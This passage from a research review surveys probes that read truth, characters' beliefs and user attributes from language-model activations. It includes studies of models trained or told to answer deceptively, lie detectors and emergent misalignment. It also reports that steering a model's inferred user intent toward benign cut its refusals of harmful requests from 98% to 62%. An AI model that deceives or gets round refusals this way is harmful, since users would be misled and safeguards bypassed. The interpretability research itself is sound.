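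If we define a model's own belief as its answer to a neutral question, a truth probe can be right where the belief is wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the accuracy of probes with that of the models' own answers in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which were already weak models by then. In GPT-J, the probe scored 88.6% on science exam questions, compared with 84.1% for the model's answers. The probe scored 62.5% to the answers' 61.8% on yes-or-no questions from web searches, and 71.0% to 50.4% on short factual claims.

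Some earlier researchers had compared such gaps to lying. Liu and colleagues found that the probe was seldom confidently right where the model was confidently wrong, except on the factual claims, where the probe also made many mistakes. Most disagreements arose because one of the two was unsure. The probe and the model did better on different questions, and a weighted average of both beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons. The comparison favoured the probe because it had been trained on labelled answers, while the model had no training on the task. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL similar training, it beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

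More recent small models show larger gaps between the accuracy of answers read from their activations and that of the answers they rate most probable. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took 50 multiple-choice questions and averaged the difference between the activations for the right and wrong answers. This gave them a direction, which they used to choose answers to new questions. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the direction got 61.1% of school science questions right, compared with 41.0% for the model's most probable answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, it scored 72% to 81% across five models of up to 8 billion parameters, compared with 29% to 40% for the models' most probable answers. Using 100 examples instead of 50 didn't help.

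Fifty labels is far fewer than the thousands that Wu and Wei's truth probes needed, but the task is easier. When all the candidates answer the same question, the effect of the topic cancels out and the probe only has to rank them. On single question–answer pairs, the direction reached an AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the model's probabilities. The direction may also pick up differences in wording between right and wrong answers. Still, truth can be partly readable in a model that gives the wrong answer even without pressure from the user.

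### Models trained to be wrong for "Bob"

A cleaner way to separate a model's output from what it knows is to train it to give wrong answers in a known way. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 datasets. Each model answers correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and makes systematic errors when the name is "Bob". In the addition dataset, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

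The researchers trained truth probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the truth always matches the answer the model is about to give, so a probe that had learned the model's answer instead of the truth would follow Bob's errors. Probes on the middle layers mostly still gave the right answer. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of activations for the two possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. When trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with baselines of 0.53 for untruthful contexts and 0.87 for truthful ones.

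In later layers, the probes sometimes followed Bob's answers instead, much as Jayabahu's ally-trained probe followed the lie at the last layer. But with truth labels from Bob's prompts, Mallen and colleagues could still read the correct answer from the final layer with an AUROC of 0.862, nearly the same as for Alice (0.867). When the training labels don't distinguish between the two signals, the one a probe picks up depends on the layer.

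Alice's answers are correct by design in these experiments, so "true" and "what Alice would say" always have the same label. The results show that a model can represent a correct answer without giving it, but not whether it represents that answer as a fact or as a particular character's opinion.

### Models told to deceive

Long and colleagues used an instruction to separate a model's output from its knowledge. They asked models to judge statements as true or false under a neutral prompt, a prompt to be honest, and a prompt to be deceptive and answer incorrectly. Under the deceptive prompt, accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 98% to 16% for Gemma-2-9B. Other models followed the instruction less often, with accuracy falling to 60% for Llama-3.1-70B and only from 96% to 92% for Mistral-7B.

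For each prompt and layer, the researchers trained a probe to predict the answer the instruction called for. Accuracy was high under all three prompts and peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, to break the activations down into thousands of more specific features. In Llama, the features under the deceptive prompt diverged most sharply from those under the honest prompt at layers 10 to 15, while the honest and neutral prompts gave similar features. Some individual features consistently flipped.

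Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the facts and switches its answer late. The probes can't establish this because they can't distinguish the truth from the instructed answer, which is always its opposite under the deceptive prompt. The same problem arises with the rivals in Jayabahu's game. A probe fitted under the neutral prompt and tested under the deceptive one would be more informative.

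### Role-play and what truth probes pick up instead

Role-play can also lead a model to say things it would not say by default. Sturgeon and colleagues lightly trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical characters. The characters' false beliefs then scored 0.43 at layer 56 on a scale from false (0) to true (1), while facts the characters would also have accepted scored 0.86.

They built their probe from plain statements and applied it to statements inside a chat. It still ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but it was at chance at layers 24 to 30. Someone who had tried only the earlier layers might have concluded that chat models don't represent truth.

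Sturgeon and colleagues put the false statements in the user's turn, so the model never had to assert them. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used falsehoods that the models wrote themselves. They had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses. They define a model's default belief by its answers as the ordinary assistant, much as Ren and colleagues define its belief, and count any contradiction of it as a lie, even in character.

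In this data, every false answer follows a character prompt, so a probe can identify the label from the prompt alone. The researchers also placed the true answers after the character prompts, and many of the eight earlier probes they tested then failed to tell true from false. To find out what the probes were detecting, they built three tests in which truth conflicts with a property that often accompanies it.

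| What a probe might track | How the test sets it against truth |
|---|---|
| How likely the text is | Worked examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the wrong answer becomes the likelier one |
| What the character believes | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so |
| Whether the answer follows instructions | The prompt asks for square brackets, and the correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)", the wrong one as "[11]" |

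Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests, but a new probe passed them all. It was trained on elementary facts and on correct and incorrect answers that conflicted with an instruction. All the probes were linear and differed mainly in their training data, so the failures of the earlier probes are stronger evidence of a problem with their training data than of the models not representing truth.

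The researchers discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong. This makes sense for a lie detector, but it means that truth and the model's default belief had the same label on every remaining question. Even the successful probe could therefore be detecting either one, which is the problem that Lu's crossed labels exposed.

### Reading one position or many

All these probes read activations at one or two fixed positions. This works for a short statement, where the activations at the last word or full stop can summarise the whole, but it can fail badly when a model reasons at length before it answers.

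Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, would eventually choose, from the part of its reasoning that it had written so far. A linear probe at layer 32, reading a single position, was right 31.85% of the time. An attention probe at the same layer was right 87.98% of the time. An attention probe gives each position a weight that depends on the activation there, and then adds up the weighted activations. In its usual form, the score for an option with weights $w$ is

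$$\text{score} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, w^{\top}x_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{q^{\top}x_i}}{\sum_j e^{q^{\top}x_j}},$$

where $x_i$ is the activation at position $i$ and the probe learns both $w$ and $q$. The vector $q$ finds the positions worth reading, and $w$ reads them.

A more flexible probe might learn to solve the questions itself. To check this, Boppana and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it reached 28%, about chance on this test. The original probe also got 68% right on a harder set of graduate-level science questions without further training. So the forthcoming answer was decodable, and the linear probe missed it because most single positions don't hold it. The attention probe also reads each position with a weighted sum, so the linear probe's low score doesn't mean that the information was in a nonlinear form.

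The answer a model is about to give is close to its own belief, and the attention probe shows when the model arrives at that answer. On general-knowledge questions, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from start to finish in 215 of 522 responses, although the model often went on weighing the options in its text. On the harder science questions, the probe's accuracy rose gradually as the model reasoned. If a model forms a belief only after several pages of reasoning, no probe can read it from the end of the question.

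If the user states a belief in one sentence and the model works out the truth over many, a probe at a single position may detect the user's belief but miss the truth. A fair comparison would test for both with the same type of probe over the same range of positions.

### Do these probes read belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann's results on negation were part of a broader argument that such probes don't measure what a model believes. To train a truth probe, we need statements we can label with confidence. On all such statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed, being easy to check online, being acceptable to scientists, or being believed by some particular person. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would pass the same tests. We can rule out some of them by choosing better statements, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that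 we can't rule them all out and still know the right labels.

They also object to treating a probe's output as the model's degree of confidence. Training penalises the probe for probabilities that don't match the labels, but nothing penalises the underlying model for this. A probe output of 0.9 is therefore the probe's best guess given the activations, and the model may hold nothing that corresponds to 90% confidence. They still regard whether language models have beliefs as largely an empirical question.

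The second objection matters little for a comparison of extractability, which only needs probes to rank cases correctly. The first is more serious. Marks and Tegmark answered part of it by adding negated statements, checking that text probability couldn't explain their results, and intervening on the activations to make the model treat false statements as true. Von Klinski and colleagues extended this approach to two further properties. But each test rules out only the property it was built for, and none rules out common belief as an explanation.

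The best test of a truth probe is whether its output behaves as a belief should, not whether it finds truth and nothing else. If a model believes a claim, it should stand by the claim when challenged and rely on it when answering other questions. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by having their role-playing models assert a false claim and then telling them that many experts disagreed. The models stood by their claims about 7% of the time when the claims scored one standard deviation below average on the truth probe, and about 27% of the time when they scored one standard deviation above. The lightly trained models defended their character's false beliefs in 14% of cases, and true statements that the character would also have accepted in 65%.

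They also studied models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, causes much broader bad behaviour. In Llama 3.3 70B, this training raised the truth scores of false claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities by 0.28. The model defended 56% of the false claims it was tested on and reasoned from 82% of them. So the probe's truth scores and the model's behaviour often change together, as the reply requires, but the match is loose. Across individual claims, the correlation was only 0.21. The deeper form of character training raised truth scores less than half as much as emergent misalignment did, yet the resulting models defended 62% of their character's false beliefs.

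This reply supports calling the probe's output a rough measure of the model's belief, but it can't separate that belief from what most people think, because the model presumably agrees with most people about most things. Questions about popular misconceptions, such as those in TruthfulQA, could help separate the two. Armstrong and colleagues found that in two of three models, the direction that picked out correct answers on TruthfulQA was almost perpendicular to the directions for school science and biology, and a direction fitted on science questions didn't carry over to TruthfulQA. We would expect this if the science direction tracked common belief. It could also come from differences in how the two sets of answers are written, and the models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters.

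## How well the beliefs of characters and users can be read

Researchers who probe for truth can look up the right labels, but there is no such reference for what somebody else believes, so many of them use a test from child psychology called the false-belief story. Something changes while a character isn't looking, and the character goes on believing what used to be true. The story's writer knows both the facts and the character's belief, and can label them separately.

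### The barista and the oat milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) took their stories from BigToM, a test set that GPT-4 wrote from templates. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Zhu and colleagues followed each version with one of two statements about the pitcher, which gives four cases:

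| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

These labels are crossed, so a probe that detects only the facts scores 50% on Noor's belief. But Noor's belief takes more work to compute. Let $o$ be $+1$ if the statement is true and $-1$ if it is false, and let $s$ be $+1$ if Noor sees the swap and $-1$ if not. Noor believes the statement exactly when

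$$o \times s = +1.$$

Suppose an activation encodes $o$ and $s$ along two separate directions, but not their product. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the two, so it can get at most three of the four rows right. Logistic regression would do worse, at chance, because the product is uncorrelated with either factor. A linear probe can read Noor's belief well only if the model has already combined what happened with what Noor saw.

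Zhu and colleagues looked for both labels in Mistral-7B, a small open model, by probing one attention head at a time. Each layer has many of these heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one. Probes decoded the facts accurately from many heads, especially in the middle layers. For the character's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. That is not far above the 75% that separate directions would allow, and choosing the best of many heads inflates the score. Still, it suggests that a few heads encode the combination.

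### Steering towards the character's view

Zhu and colleagues then asked the model what the character believed and offered two possible answers. Mistral was right in 95% of the stories where the character saw the change and in 33% of those where she missed it. Guessing would give 50%, so the model tended to answer with the facts regardless of what the character knew. Even then, this was a weakness of small models, and GPT-4 got 98% of the same false-belief questions right.

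While Mistral was answering, the researchers added the directions they had found to the activations of the most informative heads to see whether this changed the answers.

| What the added direction represents | Right when the character saw the change | Right when she missed it | Right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| "The character believes this" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
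| "This is false" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| "The character believes this, and it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The direction for the character's belief had almost no effect, although a probe could read that belief from the same heads. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a much stronger signal for the facts overpowered it. Another possible reason is that, when the model has to choose between oat and almond milk, a push towards "the character believes this" could apply to both and so favours neither, whereas a push towards "this is false" favours the answer that contradicts the facts. The null result is therefore weak evidence that characters' beliefs don't affect the model's answers.

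The joint direction doubled accuracy on false beliefs, but it also pushes the model towards the answer that contradicts the facts, which lowers accuracy when the character has seen the change. In Mistral, the gain was much larger than the loss. In DeepSeek-7B, the other model tested, accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false beliefs and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%, so much of its improvement may just come from saying more often that the character is wrong.

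The joint direction also had some effect on questions it was not fitted for. It raised Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% when the model had to predict what a mistaken character would do, and from 22% to 38% when it had to infer a mistaken belief from what the character did. On the second task, accuracy on true beliefs fell from 91% to 73%.

### Larger models and altered prompts

Two 7-billion-parameter models and one prompt wording are a narrow basis for conclusions about language models. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues therefore repeated the probing in *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), using 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They probed whole layers instead of single attention heads. Their 2025 paper, *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, gives the fuller results.

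Probes for the facts reached nearly 100% accuracy in every model family, usually in the first layers. Probes for the character's belief improved only in the middle layers and reached about 80% in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 and about 60% in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Their accuracy rose with model size.

The score for the facts is suspiciously high. Even the 70-million-parameter Pythia, which can barely follow a story, reached 95%. The events in these stories may tend to replace an expected state with an unexpected one, as when almond milk ends up in a pitcher meant for oat milk. If so, the wording of a statement would hint at whether it is true. A text floor for these stories would show how much of the 95% comes from the model. The character's belief is harder to guess from word counts, since the character believes the same statement in one version of the story and rejects it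 in the other.

Bortoletto and colleagues shuffled the labels for the character's belief to check that the probes weren't memorising their examples, and the probes' accuracy fell to chance. They also trained probes on only the few directions along which the activations vary most. These probes kept most of the accuracy, so reading the character's belief doesn't require combining weak signals spread across thousands of dimensions.

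Training the smaller models to follow instructions made characters' beliefs much easier to read. Accuracy was up to 29 points higher in the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 than in the base version. Llama-2's developers had trained the chat version on example replies and then on human preferences. But accuracy also rose by up to 26 points in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia trained only on example replies, so preference training doesn't seem necessary for the improvement. At 70 billion parameters, accuracy was only slightly higher in the chat version of Llama-2 than in the base version.

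The researchers then altered the prompt in four ways that left the story's events unchanged:

- They added ten random tokens to the statement.
- They added an irrelevant statement from another story.
- They specified that the statement was about the end of the story.
- They told the model what the character believed at the start, for example that Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

The first three prompt changes generally made the character's belief harder to read, even though specifying the time should have helped. Stating the initial belief was the only change that improved the belief probes. Probes for the facts stayed accurate throughout, falling only to around 95% with the irrelevant statement. So the representation of the character's belief, unlike that of the facts, depended on details of the prompt that should not matter.

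Steering worked better here than in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Bortoletto and colleagues averaged the difference between activations on a positive and a negative continuation of each story, and added the result at every word the model generated. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, accuracy rose from 56% to 94% on false beliefs and from 84% to 97% on true ones. The added direction may push the model towards whichever answer is correct, because it also improved accuracy in stories where the event changed nothing and nobody was mistaken. It can't just push the model to contradict the facts, since it helped with true beliefs as well as false ones.

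Results can differ for a model that takes in video. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, probed LLaVA-Next-Video on a simple grid world in which closing a door blocks a character's view. Probes on many heads, from the middle layers to the last, separated right from wrong answers about the character's belief. Li and colleagues think the grid world's simplicity helped. A high score doesn't isolate the belief itself, because an example can count as wrong either for showing the wrong character's view or for drawing the wrong conclusion from the right one.

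### How a model looks up what a character believes

The probes can read the character's belief in some places in the model, but they don't show how it gets there. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the computation in the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers ask the model what Carla believes the cup contains.

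A lookback works like a numbered cloakroom ticket. The model attaches one copy of a label to the information it may need later and takes another copy to the place where it needs the answer. An attention head there finds the matching label and brings the information forward. For Carla's cup, this happens in the following steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Carla" and "cup" hold labels for their order in the story: second character, second object.
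2. By layers 33 to 38, the activation at "coffee" holds copies of both labels, along with a label of its own: second drink.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup again. By layer 34, their labels have reached the last word of the prompt, where they match the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieve "second drink".
4. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last word holds "second drink" but not yet "coffee".
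5. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses that label to find the word "coffee", which becomes its answer.

The best evidence for the fourth step comes from an experiment by Prakash and colleagues. They wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and the drinks are new, so that the right answer is "tea". They then copied the activation at the last word of this story into the same place in the original. When the activation came from a layer after 56, the model output "tea". When it came from layers 34 to 52, the model output "beer", which is wrong in both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the copied activation evidently encoded "first drink".

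If the story also says that Bob can observe Carla, the model uses a further lookback to update what Bob knows. In layers 10 to 23, it gives the sentence about who can see whom its own label. Between layers 24 and 31, it uses that label at the words of the question and answer to retrieve information about Carla. Copying activations at the right places changed the model's answer about Bob from "unknown" to the drink in Carla's cup. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what this lookback retrieves, since two characters are too few to tell the possibilities apart.

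Characters in these stories are either right or have no view, so the stories mainly test whether the model tracks who knows what. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also operates in two other models and in the BigToM stories, where characters can be mistaken. They analysed only questions that the models answered correctly.

The mechanism matters for any comparison of how easily information can be extracted. In most of the layers where the model computes Carla's belief, the last word holds a reference to the drink, so a probe trained to recognise "coffee" there would fail until the last layers. It would fail because of the choice of label and layer, since the model already contains the necessary information.

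*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) suggests that this problem may be more general. It argues that models store what is true and what a character believes in the same kind of slot, and separate the two by how they route information to it. If so, a probe could read a value from the slot without showing whose belief it is. The paper's stories prevent a model from succeeding by repeating the most recent value or recognising a familiar test.

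The lookbacks also leave open whether a model works out somebody's belief before anyone asks about it. Prakash and colleagues always asked the model about the belief. Zhu and colleagues didn't ask, but they introduced each statement with the word "Belief", which is a hint. In ordinary conversation, users seldom ask what they themselves believe, and the model might not compute those beliefs unless its reply depends on them.

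### What a model infers about its user

Research on users has mostly studied what kind of person the user is. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 write 13,900 conversations in which the user has a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then appended an unfinished sentence from the chatbot, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes to predict the attribute from the last activation in the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, about the same as Garg's word-counting classifiers.

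Chen and colleagues also trained probes at the end of the user's message, where the model has not been asked about the attribute. Accuracy fell by only two or three points, so the information was available without such a question.

Although the wording alone revealed this information, steering can show whether the model uses it. For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They steered the model towards two opposite kinds of user and had GPT-4 judge which reply suited which user. The directions from the end of the user's message succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases, and those from the appended sentence in 80% to 93%. The directions from the appended sentence were therefore worse for steering, although they were better for detection, a pattern Bajwa and Poesio also found for sycophancy. In one case,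 the model offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii without steering, but replied that there were no direct flights when steered towards a user of low socioeconomic status.

The model gave that false reply because its representation of the user changed. Such a representation can make answers less true even when it contains no belief about the question. User attributes are therefore relevant to sycophancy, although they aren't beliefs.

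### Reading the user from real conversations

Users in invented dialogues reveal more about themselves than real users do. Real conversations are also difficult because nobody knows the right labels. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gets its labels from the model instead. Each of three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, read a conversation and answered multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user. The model's probabilities for the answers serve as the labels, so they describe what the model believes about the user, which may be wrong.

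The method then squeezes this information into a short list of numbers. One copy of the model reads the conversation. A trainable matrix $A$ compresses its activation $h$ at one layer into a user vector of only 128 numbers:

$$v = A h.$$

A second copy never sees the conversation. It receives only a question about the user, and a second matrix $B$ writes the user vector into its activation $h_S$:

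$$\tilde{h}_S = h_S + B v.$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the second copy gives the same probabilities as the model that read the conversation. The second copy gets all its information about this user through $v$, so $v$ comes to hold the information required to answer the questions. Researchers can read $v$ with linear probes or change it and write it back.

Probes on the short vector lost at most four points compared with probes on the full activation. The method made the largest difference when used to change the model's answers. When Holmov and colleagues pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards a different answer about the user, the answer changed in 78% of cases with the user vector, 21% with ordinary steering and 13% with a random direction. Answers about other attributes, which were not the target, also changed in 37% of cases.

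They also compared natural conversations with artificial ones, in which a sentence states an attribute before an unrelated task. The scores below are averaged over the possible values of each attribute, so rare values count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1. Both probes read the full activation.

| Where the probe was trained | Tested on announced attributes | Tested on natural conversations |
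|---|---|---|
| Announced attributes | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.39 to 0.43 |
| Natural conversations | 0.58 to 0.72 | 0.70 to 0.72 |

A probe that reads an announced attribute almost perfectly can therefore still be bad at reading what a model infers from ordinary conversation. Part of the drop may come from the labels, which for natural conversations are the model's own multiple-choice answers. The results are still evidence against using a probe trained on "I think the capital is Sydney" to look for the same belief in users who never state it. Even the probe trained on natural conversations scored only about 0.7, so inferred attributes are much harder to read than the scores of 94% to 98% from role-played users suggest.

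What a model infers about the user can affect whether it refuses a request. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but 62% when Holmov and colleagues rewrote the user's inferred intent from adversarial to benign and left the requests unchanged. Rewriting the user's inferred gender had about as little effect as a random change.

### When models correct a belief instead of acknowledging it

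A model could report a stated belief by copying it from the prompt, without inferring anything. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested whether models do so. In the basic version, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and offers the answers yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer is always yes. They tested 10 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 1,000 claims, half of them false, using 18 ways of expressing the belief.

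When the wording used "believe", the models were right 28 percentage points less often if the claim was false than if it was true. They tended to deny that the user held a belief the user had just stated. This is almost the reverse of sycophancy, because the truth of the claim interferes with an answer that should depend only on what the user believes.

The gap in accuracy between true and false claims depended heavily on how the user expressed the belief. It was 50 points for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain", so it doesn't simply grow with the user's confidence. When the user stated a confidence between 0% and 80%, the five largest models stayed at least 73% accurate, but at "100% confident" their accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points. With "I seriously doubt", the gap reversed, and the models were about 14 points more accurate on false claims. This reversal fits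 a model that answers "yes" when the user's attitude suits the facts, since doubt is the right attitude to a false claim.

Nguyen and Salim call this task confusion: the model checks the claim instead of answering the question about the user. They had another model sort the written reasoning by its main strategy, and 43% of it was fact-checking. On false claims, the answers that followed fact-checking were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. A harder claim might cause both the checking and the error, so they also changed the instructions:

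| How the user expresses the belief | No extra instruction | Told to check facts | Told not to check facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48% | 37% | 81% |
| "Vaguely remember" | 33% | 25% | 62% |
| "Am 80% confident" | 57% | 36% | 82% |
| "Seriously doubt" | 69% | 61% | 81% |

These accuracies are for false claims. A one-sentence instruction removed much of the problem, so in most cases the models could identify the user's belief but had been answering a different question.

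Nine of the ten models attended more to a false claim when they went on to answer wrongly. In Llama-3.1-8B, weakening this attention raised accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71%, and the model could still classify the claims as true or false nearly as well. The same change helped the other models little or not at all.

These experiments measure the model's answers, not how easily a probe could read the user's belief. But the prompt states that belief in every case, so it is readily available. A belief can therefore be easy to extract even when the model answers with the truth instead. When the user asks whether a claim is right, the model can instead agree with the user's false belief, so whether its answer follows the belief or the truth depends partly on the question.

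### From characters and attributes to a particular claim

A user's belief about Australia's capital differs from Noor's belief about the milk in what the text makes explicit.

| Case | The facts | The person's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Noor misses the swap | The story states them | The model must infer it |
| A user writes "I think the capital is Sydney" | The model must recall them | The prompt states it |
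| A user books a hotel by the Sydney Opera House to walk to the national parliament | The model must recall them | The model must infer it |

In the stories, the facts were easier to read than the character's belief, but the stories also stated the facts outright. When a user states a view, the text gives the belief and not the truth, so the story experiments are no reason to expect truth to be easier to read there. The results fit a simpler rule, that a probe most easily reads whatever the text states. Consistent with this, the only prompt change that made the character's belief easier to read was stating the character's initial belief.

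The story results apply best to the traveller. As with Noor, the model has to combine several pieces of information to work out what somebody believes, and small models did this unreliably and were easily disrupted by irrelevant text. Truth probes do well on famous facts such as the capital of Australia, so the truth is probably easier to read than the traveller's belief. For a fact that the model has learned only weakly, the belief could be easier to read.

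Results on attributes are less directly relevant to the question. None of Holmov and colleagues' 13 attributes is a belief about a particular claim. The nearest are the user's political orientation and whether the user seeks truth, confirmation or persuasion. Inferring the political orientation of the community organiser from Portland is only a first step, because the model would still have to infer what someone with those politics thinks of the voting-rights bill. A probe could decode political orientation perfectly even if the model never made that second inference. None of the attributes would reveal the traveller's mistake about Canberra.

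No published probe seems to target a user's unstated belief about a particular claim. The nearest tool is LatentQA, which Holmov and colleagues treat as complementary to their own method. It trains a second language model to answer open-ended questions about the user from the first model's activations. A researcher could use it to ask whether the traveller thinks Sydney is the capital. But the second model might infer this from activations that encode only the hotel and the planned walk, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the first model had inferred the belief.

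## Which signal stands out when a method is given no labels

Most of the probes discussed so far were trained on labelled examples of a property that researchers had chosen. Such a probe can find truth even if truth accounts for only a little of the variation in the activations. A method without labels has no chosen target, so it tends to find the most prominent property, meaning the one that accounts for the most variation. If a method of this kind is built to find truth but finds somebody's opinion, the opinion was probably more prominent than truth in those prompts.

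### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tries to find what a model knows without relying on human labels, which may be wrong. Its method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Yes" and the same question with "No". It records the activation at the end of each text, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and does the same for "No". Without this subtraction, the most obvious difference within each pair would be the final word.

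A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term rewards consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second rewards confidence, since one of the two answers should be clearly false. If a probe gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No", the loss is $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25. A probe with the probabilities swapped, 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No", also gets 0.05. The method can therefore sort answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever assignment of "true" and "false" to the groups gave the higher accuracy.

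Across five models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one model, a prompt that began with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the method's accuracy didn't fall. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a language model other than truth would be consistent in this way.

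They also tried a simpler method that doesn't use consistency. It subtracts the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most (the first principal component).

A small example shows what both methods favour. Suppose the "Yes" activation, after the averages are removed, is again a truth part plus a user part, $t\,v_T + u\,v_U$, where $t$ and $u$ are $+1$ or $-1$ depending on whether "Yes" is correct and whether the user thinks so. Both signs flip for "No", so the difference within a pair is

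$$d = 2t\,v_T + 2u\,v_U.$$

If the labels are crossed and the two directions are perpendicular, the differences have a variance of $4|v_T|^2$ along the truth direction and $4|v_U|^2$ along the user-belief direction. The first principal component is then the direction of the longer vector. The table uses $|v_T| = 1$ and $|v_U| = 1.5$, for a user who thinks Sydney is the capital. A probe of length 1 converts an activation to a probability by applying $1/(1+e^{-z})$ to the activation's position $z$ along the probe's direction.

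| | Truth direction | User's-view direction |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the "Yes" text | −1 | +1.5 |
| Position of the "No" text | +1 | −1.5 |
| Difference | −2 | +3 |
| Variance of the difference over many questions | 4 | 9 |
| $p^+$ and $p^-$ | 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.82 and 0.18 |
| Contrast-consistent loss | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Both methods prefer the user's view here, even though truth is just as consistent.

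### Why the loss can't single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the best possible loss. Let $h$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest. The property could be that the user thinks the answer is "Yes", or that the question has an even number of letters. Take the probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Its loss is

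$$\left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min(h,\, 1-h)^2 = 0.$$

The loss compares only the two answers to the same question, not answers to different questions or facts about the world. A user's opinion satisfies it as easily as the truth does, because someone who thinks the answer is "Yes" also thinks it isn't "No".

Their second theorem covers probes with an imperfect loss. For any probe and any yes-or-no property, there is another probe with exactly the same loss that classifies the questions by that property. The new probe replaces each probability $p$ with $1-p$ on every question where the original probe and the property disagree. This leaves the loss unchanged, once a small correction makes the confidence term treat 0 and 1 alike.

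The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe could produce the same outputs from real activations, which probably don't encode whether a question has an even number of letters. In practice, the method's results depend on which features the activations encode and how strongly they encode them.

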